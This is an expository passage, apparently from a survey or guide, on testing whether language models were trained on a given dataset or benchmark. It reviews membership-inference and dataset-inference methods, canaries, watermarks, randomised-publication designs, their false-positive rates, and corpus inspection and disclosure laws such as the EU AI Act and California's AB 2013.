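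The main confound is that capable models are good at distinguishing human writing from a paraphrase. Even in books published after its training cutoff, GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o mini, 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25% for guessing. This ability affects both groups of books, so it need not create a gap between them, but it leaves less room for memory to improve the score. Rosenblat and colleagues expect the gap for single paragraphs could disappear once the success rate on unseen books passes about 96%.

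GPT-4o mini is a doubtful control. The researchers argue that changes in language over time can't explain GPT-4o's result, because GPT-4o mini has the same cutoff date and shows almost no gap. But GPT-4o mini is a weaker model, so it might be worse at detecting such changes.

### Counting overlap in sampled continuations

A model may reproduce parts of a text without getting a whole passage right. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give a model the first half of a text, collect 50 or 100 different continuations, and measure how much of the real second half appears in them:

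Coverage = (tokens of the real ending inside a shared run of at least L tokens) / (all tokens of the real ending)

Suppose the real ending is "the ferry leaves at noon from the north pier" and L is 3, counting words as tokens. The continuation "our ferry leaves at noon from platform two" shares a run of five words with the nine-word ending, so its coverage is 5/9, or 56%. The method then combines the coverage of all the continuations, for example by taking the highest.

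On WikiMIA-24, an update of WikiMIA with non-members from after 1 March 2024, the AUC was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. DE-COP reached only 0.56 and 0.50 on the same articles. But members and non-members still differ in subject, and a model that knows about an event can continue an article about it with facts that happen to use the same words as the original.

To reduce this problem, Hallinan and colleagues built a harder collection that pairs a 2016 version of an article's summary with a version from 2024 or later. The AUC on these texts fell to 0.57 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-4o, so most of the success on WikiMIA-24 probably came from differences in subject. The harder collection may also understate the method's accuracy. GPT-4o's training data probably included versions of the articles from between 2016 and 2023, and some of these may be closer to the newer version than to the 2016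 one.

The researchers conclude that OpenAI's newer models are more resistant to membership inference. This is true on the harder collection, where GPT-3.5 Instruct had an AUC of 0.64, but on WikiMIA-24 the newer models are easier to test than the older ones. The method also worked on the data used to fine-tune TÜLU, a family of open models, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.85. In that test, the members came from instruction datasets the developers had chosen and the non-members from datasets they had rejected, so a difference in style could explain part of the result.

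### Embeddings that measure output

Some text tests use embeddings, so they are easy to confuse with embedding probes. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to write out items from four psychological questionnaires, given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. They used OpenAI's larger embedding model to compute the cosine similarity between each generated item and the original.

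The average similarity was 0.31. As a baseline, the researchers also compared each item with a short definition of the trait it measures, which gave an average of 0.32. The typical model's attempt was therefore no closer to the real item than the definition was. GPT-5 scored much higher, averaging 0.56 overall and 0.67 on the Big Five Inventory, a popular personality questionnaire with a baseline of 0.32. It also filled in 84% of that questionnaire's hidden keywords. GPT-5 very probably trained on the questionnaire's wording, but the similarity scores don't support the same claim about most of the other models.

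Han and colleagues also count it as memorisation when a model knows which trait an item measures, which the models did almost perfectly. But a model can work this out by reading the item, since anyone who understands English can tell that an item about being talkative concerns extraversion.

The embedding model in this study only measures how similar two texts are in meaning, which a human reader could also judge. The evidence about GPT-5's training is the text GPT-5 wrote, and the vectors add nothing to it. High similarity is weaker evidence of training on the dataset than shared wording, because a good paraphrase written from general knowledge would also score well.

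### Predictions with and without context

The newest text-only method avoids asking the model to reproduce anything long. It is a version of CoDeC, the test that adds other examples from the dataset to the prompt. For each token xₜ, with the added examples as context C, CoDeC computes:

log P(xₜ | C, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the dataset is new to the model, examples from it in the prompt show the usual format and vocabulary, and the model's predictions improve. If the model has already learned the dataset, the examples add little and can interfere with what it memorised. Measuring this change requires token probabilities, which most closed chat services don't provide.

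Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, replace the probabilities with a simple check of whether the model's next token is correct. The test has four steps:

1. Pick a text from the dataset and find the three other texts in the dataset that share the most vocabulary with it. The first 100 tokens of each form the context.
2. Choose up to 16 positions in the text where the preceding words also occur in the context. If both contain "the present disclosure relates to", for example, the test asks for the token that follows.
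3. At each position, give the model the true text up to that point and ask for the next token, once with the context and once without it.
4. Count the positions where the context turned a wrong prediction into a right one (helpful changes) and those where it did the opposite (harmful changes).

The score is the share of changes that were harmful:

S = harmful / (helpful + harmful)

On a patent that the small model Pythia 410M had trained on, the context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, so S is 11/13, or 0.85. On a patent from 2025, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, so S is 0.09. The prediction changes at only about 10% of positions, called "tells". Choosing positions by shared wording finds tells more often than choosing at random, and reaches the same accuracy with about a third of the queries. Testing 100 texts takes at most 3,200 queries.

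The researchers tested the method on 11 open models with public training data, ranging from 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They scored each dataset as a whole and compared datasets in a model's training data with datasets outside it, most of which were newer than the model.

| Test | What it needs | Average AUC for whole datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovering the Tells | Text only | 0.952 |
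| Word-for-word continuation | Text only | 0.732 |
| SimMIA, based on sampled output | Text only | 0.674 |
| SA-MIA, based on sampled output | Text only | 0.562 |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | 0.961 |
| Min-K% Prob | Token probabilities | 0.599 |

For single texts, the new method's AUC was only 0.780, so much of its accuracy comes from pooling.

As in many earlier studies, the seen and unseen datasets differ in more than membership, and a text-only classifier separated them with an AUC of 0.718. Lau and colleagues checked whether their score relies on such differences by fine-tuning Pythia 410M on GSM8K, on MBPP, on both or on neither. A text-only classifier separates the two benchmarks perfectly. When the model had trained on both or neither, the score barely separated them, with AUCs of 0.529 and 0.511. When it had trained on only one, the AUC was 0.949 or 0.960, and the benchmark it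 had trained on got the higher score. This is good evidence that the score responds to training, although the model made four passes over the data.

A larger experiment randomly assigned 16 datasets to be seen or unseen, fine-tuned 14 models for one pass, and reached an AUC of 0.858. Counting how often the model predicted the next token correctly did better, with an AUC of up to 0.935. The researchers expected this because fine-tuning on a few datasets makes a model much better at predicting them. With ordinary pretraining, the same count reached an AUC of only 0.791.

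At a threshold meant to flag 5% of unseen datasets, the method correctly flagged 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. Six of those nine errors involved the same collection of 2025 patents, tested on different models. Most of the models had trained on older patents, so the new ones probably resembled their training data in style and vocabulary. The false-positive rate for a particular dataset can therefore be far above the 5% average.

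This would be a serious problem for the mathematics benchmark. Lau and colleagues say their score measures how similar a dataset is to the training corpus, and they consider random splits of one source unsuitable for testing it. In experiments by Zarzecki and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the new method, CoDeC flagged both the training and the test texts of the Pile. If a model had trained on the published half of the benchmark, the unpublished half might well score just as high. Both halves might also score that high if the model had trained only on other olympiad problems.

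### An audit of five commercial models

Lau and colleagues then tried the method on Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for at most $133 in total. Their controls were Reddit posts from 2026 and problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The method needs prefill, a feature that lets the tester write the beginning of the model's reply and have the model continue it. In tests, open models predicted the right token about 73% of the time with prefill. When the same text was in the user's message, they did so less than 2% of the time, because they answered the text instead of continuing it.

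Even with prefill, the Claude models usually replied as an assistant would. Without context, they did so in 93% of replies and gave the right token at only about 1% of positions, so the resulting scores are meaningless. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 got a perfect 1.00 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from three changes in a single text. The researchers do not treat any of the Claude scores as evidence of contamination.

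The other three models continued the text, but their scores on likely training data were close to the controls.

| Texts | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles from the Pile | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Medical papers from the Pile | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| AIME 2026 (control) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
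| Reddit 2026 (control) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

DeepSeek almost certainly trained its models on Wikipedia, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on Wikipedia than on both controls. A low score therefore can't show that a model wasn't trained on GSM8K or MMLU. The controls are also imperfect. Only 25 AIME problems were long enough to use, and the developers of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro do not state a cutoff date, so these models may have trained on some of the 2026 texts. Kimi's provider also required some randomness in the output, but randomness weakened the method only slightly in tests on open models.

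### Why more capable models weaken the signal

The score depends on how often a model is right without any context, because context can correct only wrong predictions and spoil only right ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that context corrects 20% of wrong predictions and spoils 5% of right ones, and that neither of two models has seen the text. Over 1,000 positions, a weak model that is right 40% of the time without context has 120 helpful changes and 20 harmful ones, so S is 0.14. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time has 40 of each, so S is 0.50.

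The stronger model's score is higher although neither model has any memory of the text. A high score can indicate training in small models because they predict unfamiliar text badly. A very capable model predicts unfamiliar text nearly as well as text it has seen, so the two produce similar scores. There are also fewer changes to count, 80 instead of 140 in this example, which makes each score noisier. Lau and colleagues suggest that future tests concentrate on difficult or unusual passages, where even strong models make mistakes.

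Other text tests have the same weakness, because a capable model can guess correct answers. GPT-4o succeeded 78% of the time on books it had not seen, and a model that knows more chemistry will fill in more of the hidden words in a chemistry question. But larger models also memorise more. Llama 2 70B restored about seven times as many hard words in novels as the 7-billion-parameter version. A more capable model is therefore more likely to reproduce arbitrary details exactly, but its correct answers are harder to interpret when a good guesser could also have produced them.

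### When an embedding probe and a text test disagree

Suppose the author finds a clear excess of similarity in the company's embedding service, but the chat model does no better on published questions than on unpublished ones. The company may have trained only the embedding model on the benchmark, or it may have trained the chat model on it too, with an effect too weak for the text test to detect. To choose between these explanations, the author can run the same text test on an old, widely copied benchmark that the chat model almost certainly trained on. If the test doesn't detect that benchmark either, its negative result for the new one is almost no evidence that the chat model wasn't trained on it. Even if the test does detect the old benchmark, it could still miss one that had far fewer copies in the training data.

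If the chat model completes published benchmark questions with their exact names and numbers but the embedding service shows no trace of them, the text result should count for more because it comes from the model suspected of training on the benchmark. The embedding model may be older than the benchmark.

Agreement between the two tests is weaker evidence if both used the same controls. If the published questions are plainer than the unpublished ones, their vectors may be closer to those of their answers, and their endings will be easier to guess. Both tests would then suggest contamination because the published questions are plainer, whether or not the model was trained on them.

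### Failure to reproduce a text

A model's failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. In the tests on open models, the word-for-word method detected only 51 of 129 datasets that the models had certainly trained on, and wrongly flagged 8 of 168 others. If an author initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company used a dataset, a positive result with those error rates would raise the probability to 89%, while a negative result would lower it only to 39%. A negative result would lower it even less for a commercial model that blocks long quotations.

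The *New York Times* said in its lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 had memorised 100 of its articles. When Ravichander and colleagues prompted the models with the opening passages from the lawsuit, the models no longer reproduced the articles exactly, probably because of later training or output filters. GPT-4's continuations did not distinguish these articles from 100 CNN articles published after its cutoff, but the test with hidden words flagged 44 of the *Times* articles and 24 of the CNN ones. A tester who had tried only the continuations would have missed this gap, though the two outlets' different styles may explain some of it.

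Small models also recover less of a dataset than larger ones. GPT-4o mini recovered 8.47% of the MovieLens titles, about a tenth of GPT-4o's share. OpenAI may well have trained both models on the list, since the smaller model's lower storage capacity could explain the gap.

In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2025) wanted to test language models on tabular data the models had not seen. They found signs of partial memorisation for 62% of their 13 public datasets. Rather than assume the rest were new to the models, they added two private, unpublished medical datasets that the models could not have seen in pretraining.

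## Tests with a known false-positive rate

Testers can use private datasets for texts that a model cannot have seen, but not to measure how often a test would wrongly indicate that a developer trained on a dataset. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that, for most tests, nobody outside the developer's company can measure this rate.

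### Why the rate is usually unknown

Zhang and colleagues define the false-positive rate with an imagined coin toss. The developer collects a corpus that contains the dataset, tosses a coin, and deletes the dataset before training if the coin lands heads. To measure the false-positive rate, a tester would need many models trained on the corpus without the dataset. An outsider has neither the corpus nor the training procedure, and could not afford to train even one large model.

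A test's false-positive rate is the share of all possible models trained without the dataset that the test would wrongly flag. Testers usually estimate it by running the test on one model with other texts that the model hasn't seen and counting the false alarms. This estimate can be wrong, because models may respond differently to the dataset than to the other texts. Suppose that half of all models trained without the dataset would have a low loss on it, while every model has a high loss on every other unseen text. A test that looks for a low loss then has a false-positive rate of 50%, but testers would estimate a rate of zero from the other texts.

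Comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date reduces differences in age, but the developer may have collected texts from that source much earlier than the cutoff. For example, OpenLLaMA's cutoff is February 2023. If its developers used a copy of arXiv from 2022, no paper from February 2023 is in the training data, even if thousands of older ones are.

Unpublished drafts could also serve as a comparison, but publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every passage of the books from its corpus, the published text would still be more familiar to the model than a version about Leo Osborne, because the web contains many reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record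 Membership Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that a positive score can't distinguish exposure to an exact text from exposure to close variants of it.

The argument rules out a guaranteed false-positive rate, but weaker evidence can still be useful. Control models partly answer the first objection because each was trained without the dataset. But a few older models trained on different corpora are a poor sample of the models this developer might have trained, so they can more easily show that a test is bad than confirm that it is good.

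### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, pool weak evidence from many texts in five steps:

1. The author supplies published texts and private texts from the same source. The tester splits each group in two.
2. For the first half of each group, the tester computes 52 scores per text from the model's losses. They include Min-K% Prob and comparisons with altered copies of the text.
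3. The tester fits a linear model that uses the scores to predict whether a text is published or private. This gives more weight to the scores that work on this kind of text.
4. The linear model turns the scores of each text in the second half into a single number.
5. A t-test compares the average numbers of the two groups, taking into account how much they vary within each group.

Maini and colleagues compared 1,000 training texts with 1,000 validation texts from each of the 20 parts of the Pile, counting a p-value below 0.1 as a positive result. On the largest Pythia model, the p-value was 0.01 or lower for every part. When they compared two halves of the validation texts, which the model had not seen, every p-value was at least 0.58.

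Twenty results without a false positive are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A test with a true rate of 14% would produce no false positives in 20 attempts about 5% of the time. The check also compared validation texts only with each other, so it could not detect differences between training and validation texts that existed before training, such as those that removing duplicates can create. Running the test on a model trained on another corpus would have been more informative. However, the signal was stronger in larger models and in models trained on data that still contained duplicates, as we would expect if it came from memorization.

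Private texts that match the published ones closely enough are also hard to find. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They then compared two groups of the remaining posts, neither of which the model had trained on. The test gave a false positive in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

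The researchers attribute this to small differences in topic between posts. The t-test probably contributes by treating passages as independent even when up to 25 come from one post. The mathematics benchmark's author should therefore keep variants of the same problem together when dividing the questions, and count them as one unit in the test.

To avoid needing private texts, Zhao and colleagues generate substitutes. They fine-tune Llama 3 8B on some of the author's passages, then give it the beginnings of other passages and have it write new endings. GPT-4 paraphrases work badly as substitutes because a text-only classifier can tell them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.52 for the generated endings.

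Since a small difference remains, the test uses two classifiers trained to separate real endings from generated ones. The first uses only the text, and the second also uses membership scores from the suspect model. The test is positive for inclusion if the second classifier does better than the first by more than chance would explain.

At a threshold of 0.05, this test gave the right answer for the blog and for 16 parts of the Pile. The margin was narrow, with p-values as high as 0.04 for texts the model had seen and as low as 0.06 for texts it had not. At the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used, the test would have wrongly flagged four of the 16 unseen sets. On those four, the suspect model's scores slightly improved the classifier. A much stronger model might recognise human writing better and cause more false positives.

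Both versions need the model's losses, but Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, use only its text output. They take five open models that have not seen the dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They keep the questions for which fine-tuning moved every model's reply much closer to the dataset's answer. They then ask the suspect model these questions. If most of its replies are clearly closer to the fine-tuned copies' replies than to the originals', they conclude that its developer used the dataset.

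The method classified all 40 suspect models correctly for each of four instruction datasets. In a harder test, the suspect models had trained on one half of a dataset and the method checked for the other half. It wrongly flagged 2 of 20 publicly released models on one dataset and 3 of 20 on another. Adding more varied reference models reduced these errors. But the majority rule does not produce a p-value, so the false-positive rate for a new dataset is unknown. The method also discards very short replies and needs distinctive answers, so the mathematics benchmark would need worked solutions rather than bare numbers.

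### How many texts a test needs

Researchers can compare versions of an open model trained with and without particular documents, which outsiders cannot do for a closed model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with extra documents inserted. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The OLMo team's own run, which used the same data in the same order, shows what the model would have been like without the insertions.

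When previously unseen documents were inserted into the training data once, their average token probability rose about 2% more than that of the paired documents left out. The inserted document gained more in 85% of pairs. The gain is still poor evidence about a single document, because at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

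Pooling made a large difference. With 13 pairs, the test would detect the insertions 80% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%. It needed 14 pairs when the researchers replaced the OLMo team's matching run with another that used the same data in a different order. It needed 87 with the public checkpoint from before this stage, the easiest reference for an outsider to get. The mathematics benchmark has enough questions for any of these, but nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra's token probabilities or a comparable reference for it.

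The experiment also shows that poor controls can cause false positives. The arXiv papers that were left out gained about 4%, probably because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. That is more than the 2% that a paper gained from being inserted. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly reported inclusion in over 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not help, because the difference between the two sources does not average out.

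Banaei and colleagues found that about 89% of the average effect survived instruction training and reinforcement learning, which is more encouraging for testers than the earlier report that reinforcement learning hid contamination in a Qwen model. But they measured the effect against a nearly ideal reference. Without a reference, no score had an AUC above 0.57, even before the later training.

### Publishing one of 1,000 versions

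Zhang and colleagues accept tests whose randomness comes from the dataset instead of from training. For example, a benchmark's author could write 1,000 versions, publish one at random and keep the other 999 private. Later, the author would compute the same score for all 1,000 versions on the company's model.

If the model's training didn't depend on the draw, the same version would have scored highest whichever one the author published. The draw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that version, so if the published version ranks first, p = 1/1000. More generally, if the author counts any of the top k ranks among N versions as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. This holds even if some versions are plainer than others, because each was equally likely to be drawn. The test also doesn't require retraining the model.

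The guarantee depends on the draw being random and on the author being able to prove it, for example by depositing all the versions and a record of the draw with a third party. The author must also choose the score in advance. The rest of the corpus must be independent of the draw. If people copied the published version into forums, a positive result could come from those copies.

An embedding score works here too, because the argument does not depend on what the score measures. The author could write two equivalent wordings of each question, such as "Find x" and "Determine x", and build each version by tossing a coin to choose the wording of each question. The author would then send all 2,000 wordings and 1,000 answers to the embedding service. A version's score is the average cosine similarity between its questions and their answers.

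Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two wordings of a question typically differ by 0.02 in their similarity to the answer. Each coin toss moves a question's similarity 0.01 above or below the midpoint, so the versions' scores, averaged over 1,000 questions, have a standard deviation of 0.01 / √1000 ≈ 0.0003. The best of 999 private versions will usually score about 3.2 standard deviations, or 0.001, above the average.

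Suppose training raised the similarity of each published wording by 0.002 more than its alternative's. The other versions share the published wording on about half of the questions, so the published version's average similarity would rise about 0.001 more than theirs. The published version would then rank first about half the time. In the earlier example with 200 pairs, even an excess of 0.005 was too small to detect. This design is more sensitive because it compares two wordings of the same question.

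The real effect could be much smaller than 0.002, because developers build embedding models to give equivalent wordings similar vectors. The test would then probably miss a dataset that was used in training, but its false-positive rate would not rise. The 1 in 1,000 rate applies only to the embedding model, not to the company's chat model.

### Strings, numbers and watermarks

A planted random string is called a canary. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random nine-digit number to each news article, or hiding a string in a web page's code, where readers are unlikely to see and quote it. The publisher later checks whether the model gives the planted string a lower loss than other strings that could have been drawn at random. A benchmark's author could put such a string at the top of the file, but a developer may remove it when cleaning the training data.

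*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses a t-test to compare the model's log-probabilities on planted phrases with those on matched control queries. Its false-positive rate depends on how well the controls match, so it lacks the guarantee that some other tests with planted text have.

Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction, in which the model writes out a long passage from the dataset. They approximate the false-positive rate as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. A long and unpredictable passage has so many plausible outputs that the rate is practically zero. But nobody can count the plausible outputs exactly, and the formula assumes they are about equally likely.

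The benchmark's author can remove this uncertainty by drawing some details at random before publication. Suppose each of the 1,000 questions contains a number drawn at random from 100 to 999, as in "Mira has 483 stamps", and the rest of the question does not reveal it. The author hides the number and asks the chat model to fill it in. A model that was never trained on the questions has a 1 in 900 chance of guessing each number, so it would get about one right, and would get ten or more right only about 3 times in 10 million. The test needs only text output, so the author could run it on GPT-6 Astra. It could still miss a benchmark that the model was trained on but did not memorise.

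A data watermark spreads the random signal across the whole dataset. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026), the dataset's author secretly draws 250 pairs of fairly common words, such as "primarily" and "occurs". A language model then edits the dataset's questions so that the words in each pair appear together more often. To test a model, the author has it write 20,000 questions and measures how strongly the words in every possible pair go together, compared with the original dataset.

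Suppose 2% of all possible pairs are associated more strongly than a set threshold. A secret list of 250 randomly drawn pairs would contain about five of these if the model had never been exposed to it, and the chance of it containing 15 or more would be about 2 in 10,000. As with the 1,000 versions, the guarantee on the false-positive rate comes from the random draw, so it holds for any model.

Huang and colleagues tried the watermark on four open models and three benchmarks of 1,000 questions each. The test was positive at the 5% level in 58 of 60 runs. It also worked when the benchmark made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. All the experiments used fine-tuning, with three passes over the data in the main ones. In a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, a few hundred word pairs from one benchmark would probably have no measurable effect on the questions a model writes.

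An earlier watermark, STAMP, can reportedly exceed its nominal false-positive rate on uncontaminated models. STAMP uses a t-test to compare the model's perplexity on a published rewording with its perplexity on private rewordings. The published rewording may happen to be easier to predict across all the questions, which could produce a significant result without any exposure. Ranking the published rewording among the private ones would avoid this.

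### Tests for datasets that are already public

Most authors released their datasets without planting anything, but a test can sometimes use the order of the entries instead. Oren and colleagues proposed checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's published order than to random ones. The tester joins the questions in the published order, computes the model's probability for the whole text, and repeats this for 999 random orders. If the published order has the highest probability, p = 1/1000. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) describes the false-positive guarantee of such tests as exact.

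The guaranteed false-positive rate holds only if the published order was arbitrary. If the author sorted the questions from easy to hard, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file. Huang and colleagues point out that the test also fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training. The test needs the model's probability for text that the tester supplies, which current closed chat services do not return.

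An author who published a random half of the questions can compute the difference between the model's average scores on the published and unpublished questions, then randomly reassign the "published" and "unpublished" labels 999 times and recompute the difference each time. If the real difference is the largest of the 1,000, p = 1/1000. This test works with any score and has the same conditions as the test with 1,000 versions, so discussion of the published questions on other websites counts as exposure. An author who has neither a random order nor a random half can only use verbatim extraction or tests whose false-positive rate is an estimate.

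### When a good detector still misleads

The earlier formula for the share of accusations that are correct also applies to whole datasets. Suppose a company trained on 10 of 100 datasets, and a test detects 89% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These rates are close to those Lau and colleagues reported for their text-only test on open models. On average, the test would flag 8.9 of the 10 and 4.5 of the other 90, so about a third of the positive results would be wrong.

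| False-positive rate | Correct positives | Wrong positives | Share of positives that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9 | 4.5 | 34% |
| 1% | 8.9 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 8.9 | 0.09 | 1% |

The table assumes that detection stays at 89%, although a stricter threshold would normally lower it. If the company had used only one of the 100 datasets, 85% of the positive results at the 5% level would be wrong.

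Selective reporting makes false positives a bigger problem. If 100 authors each test a company that used none of their datasets, about five will get a positive result at the 5% level, and those five are the most likely to publish. A reader who sees only one accusation can't tell how many tests found nothing. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, usually none of the 100 authors would have a false accusation to publish.

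The false discovery rate is the expected share of positive results that are wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit this rate when testing many individual texts, and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar aim. Limiting the rate can leave few positive results. When Banaei and colleagues set the limit at 5%, they identified no inserted documents with their main score, even in groups where half of the documents were inserted.

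A correct positive result also doesn't show how much a benchmark score was inflated. Singh measured inflation directly with multiple-choice programming tasks whose answers a model could not work out without private information. Fine-tuning on that information raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. Each piece of information appeared dozens of times in the fine-tuning data, so these figures do not predict the effect of one copy in a pretraining corpus.

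### Inspecting the corpus

Searching the corpus avoids most of these problems, but it requires the developer to publish the data or give someone access to it. Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 TiB of OLMo 2's released training data for runs of at least 40 words from their candidate documents. They found and removed 156 documents that they would otherwise have treated as unseen.

A search also needs a rule for what counts as a match. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) checked 20,686 documents from an archive of Black writing against OLMo 2's data, sentence by sentence. They classified a document as seen if its sentences had at least 100 matches in total, and about 21% of the documents met this threshold.

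This rule can make mistakes in both directions. One common short sentence that appears on 100 web pages is enough to flag a document, while a letter of 60 distinctive sentences that the corpus contains once has only 60 matches and is not flagged. The flagged documents were on average more than three times as long as the others, which may partly reflect the rule. The rule was reasonable for the researchers, who wanted to discard anything the model might have seen. An accusation that a model was trained on a document would need a stricter rule, such as one requiring a long run of consecutive matching sentences.

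A lawsuit may provide access to a closed corpus. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during discovery, and a court can order a company to let the other side's experts inspect its training data. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions about its use of books, without any technical analysis of the model. Few benchmark authors could afford a lawsuit, and court orders often keep the material confidential.

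Disclosure laws require much less than a searchable corpus. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. In the European Commission's template, providers name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets they used for a type of content, such as text. They also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A benchmark of 100,000 tokens would be far below the 3% threshold, and naming the website that hosts it would not show whether the provider had collected the benchmark file.

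California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners and whether they include copyrighted material. If a company names the benchmark in either summary, it has admitted using it, and the author needs no statistical test. The author can infer almost nothing from an omission, because neither law requires a complete list of files.
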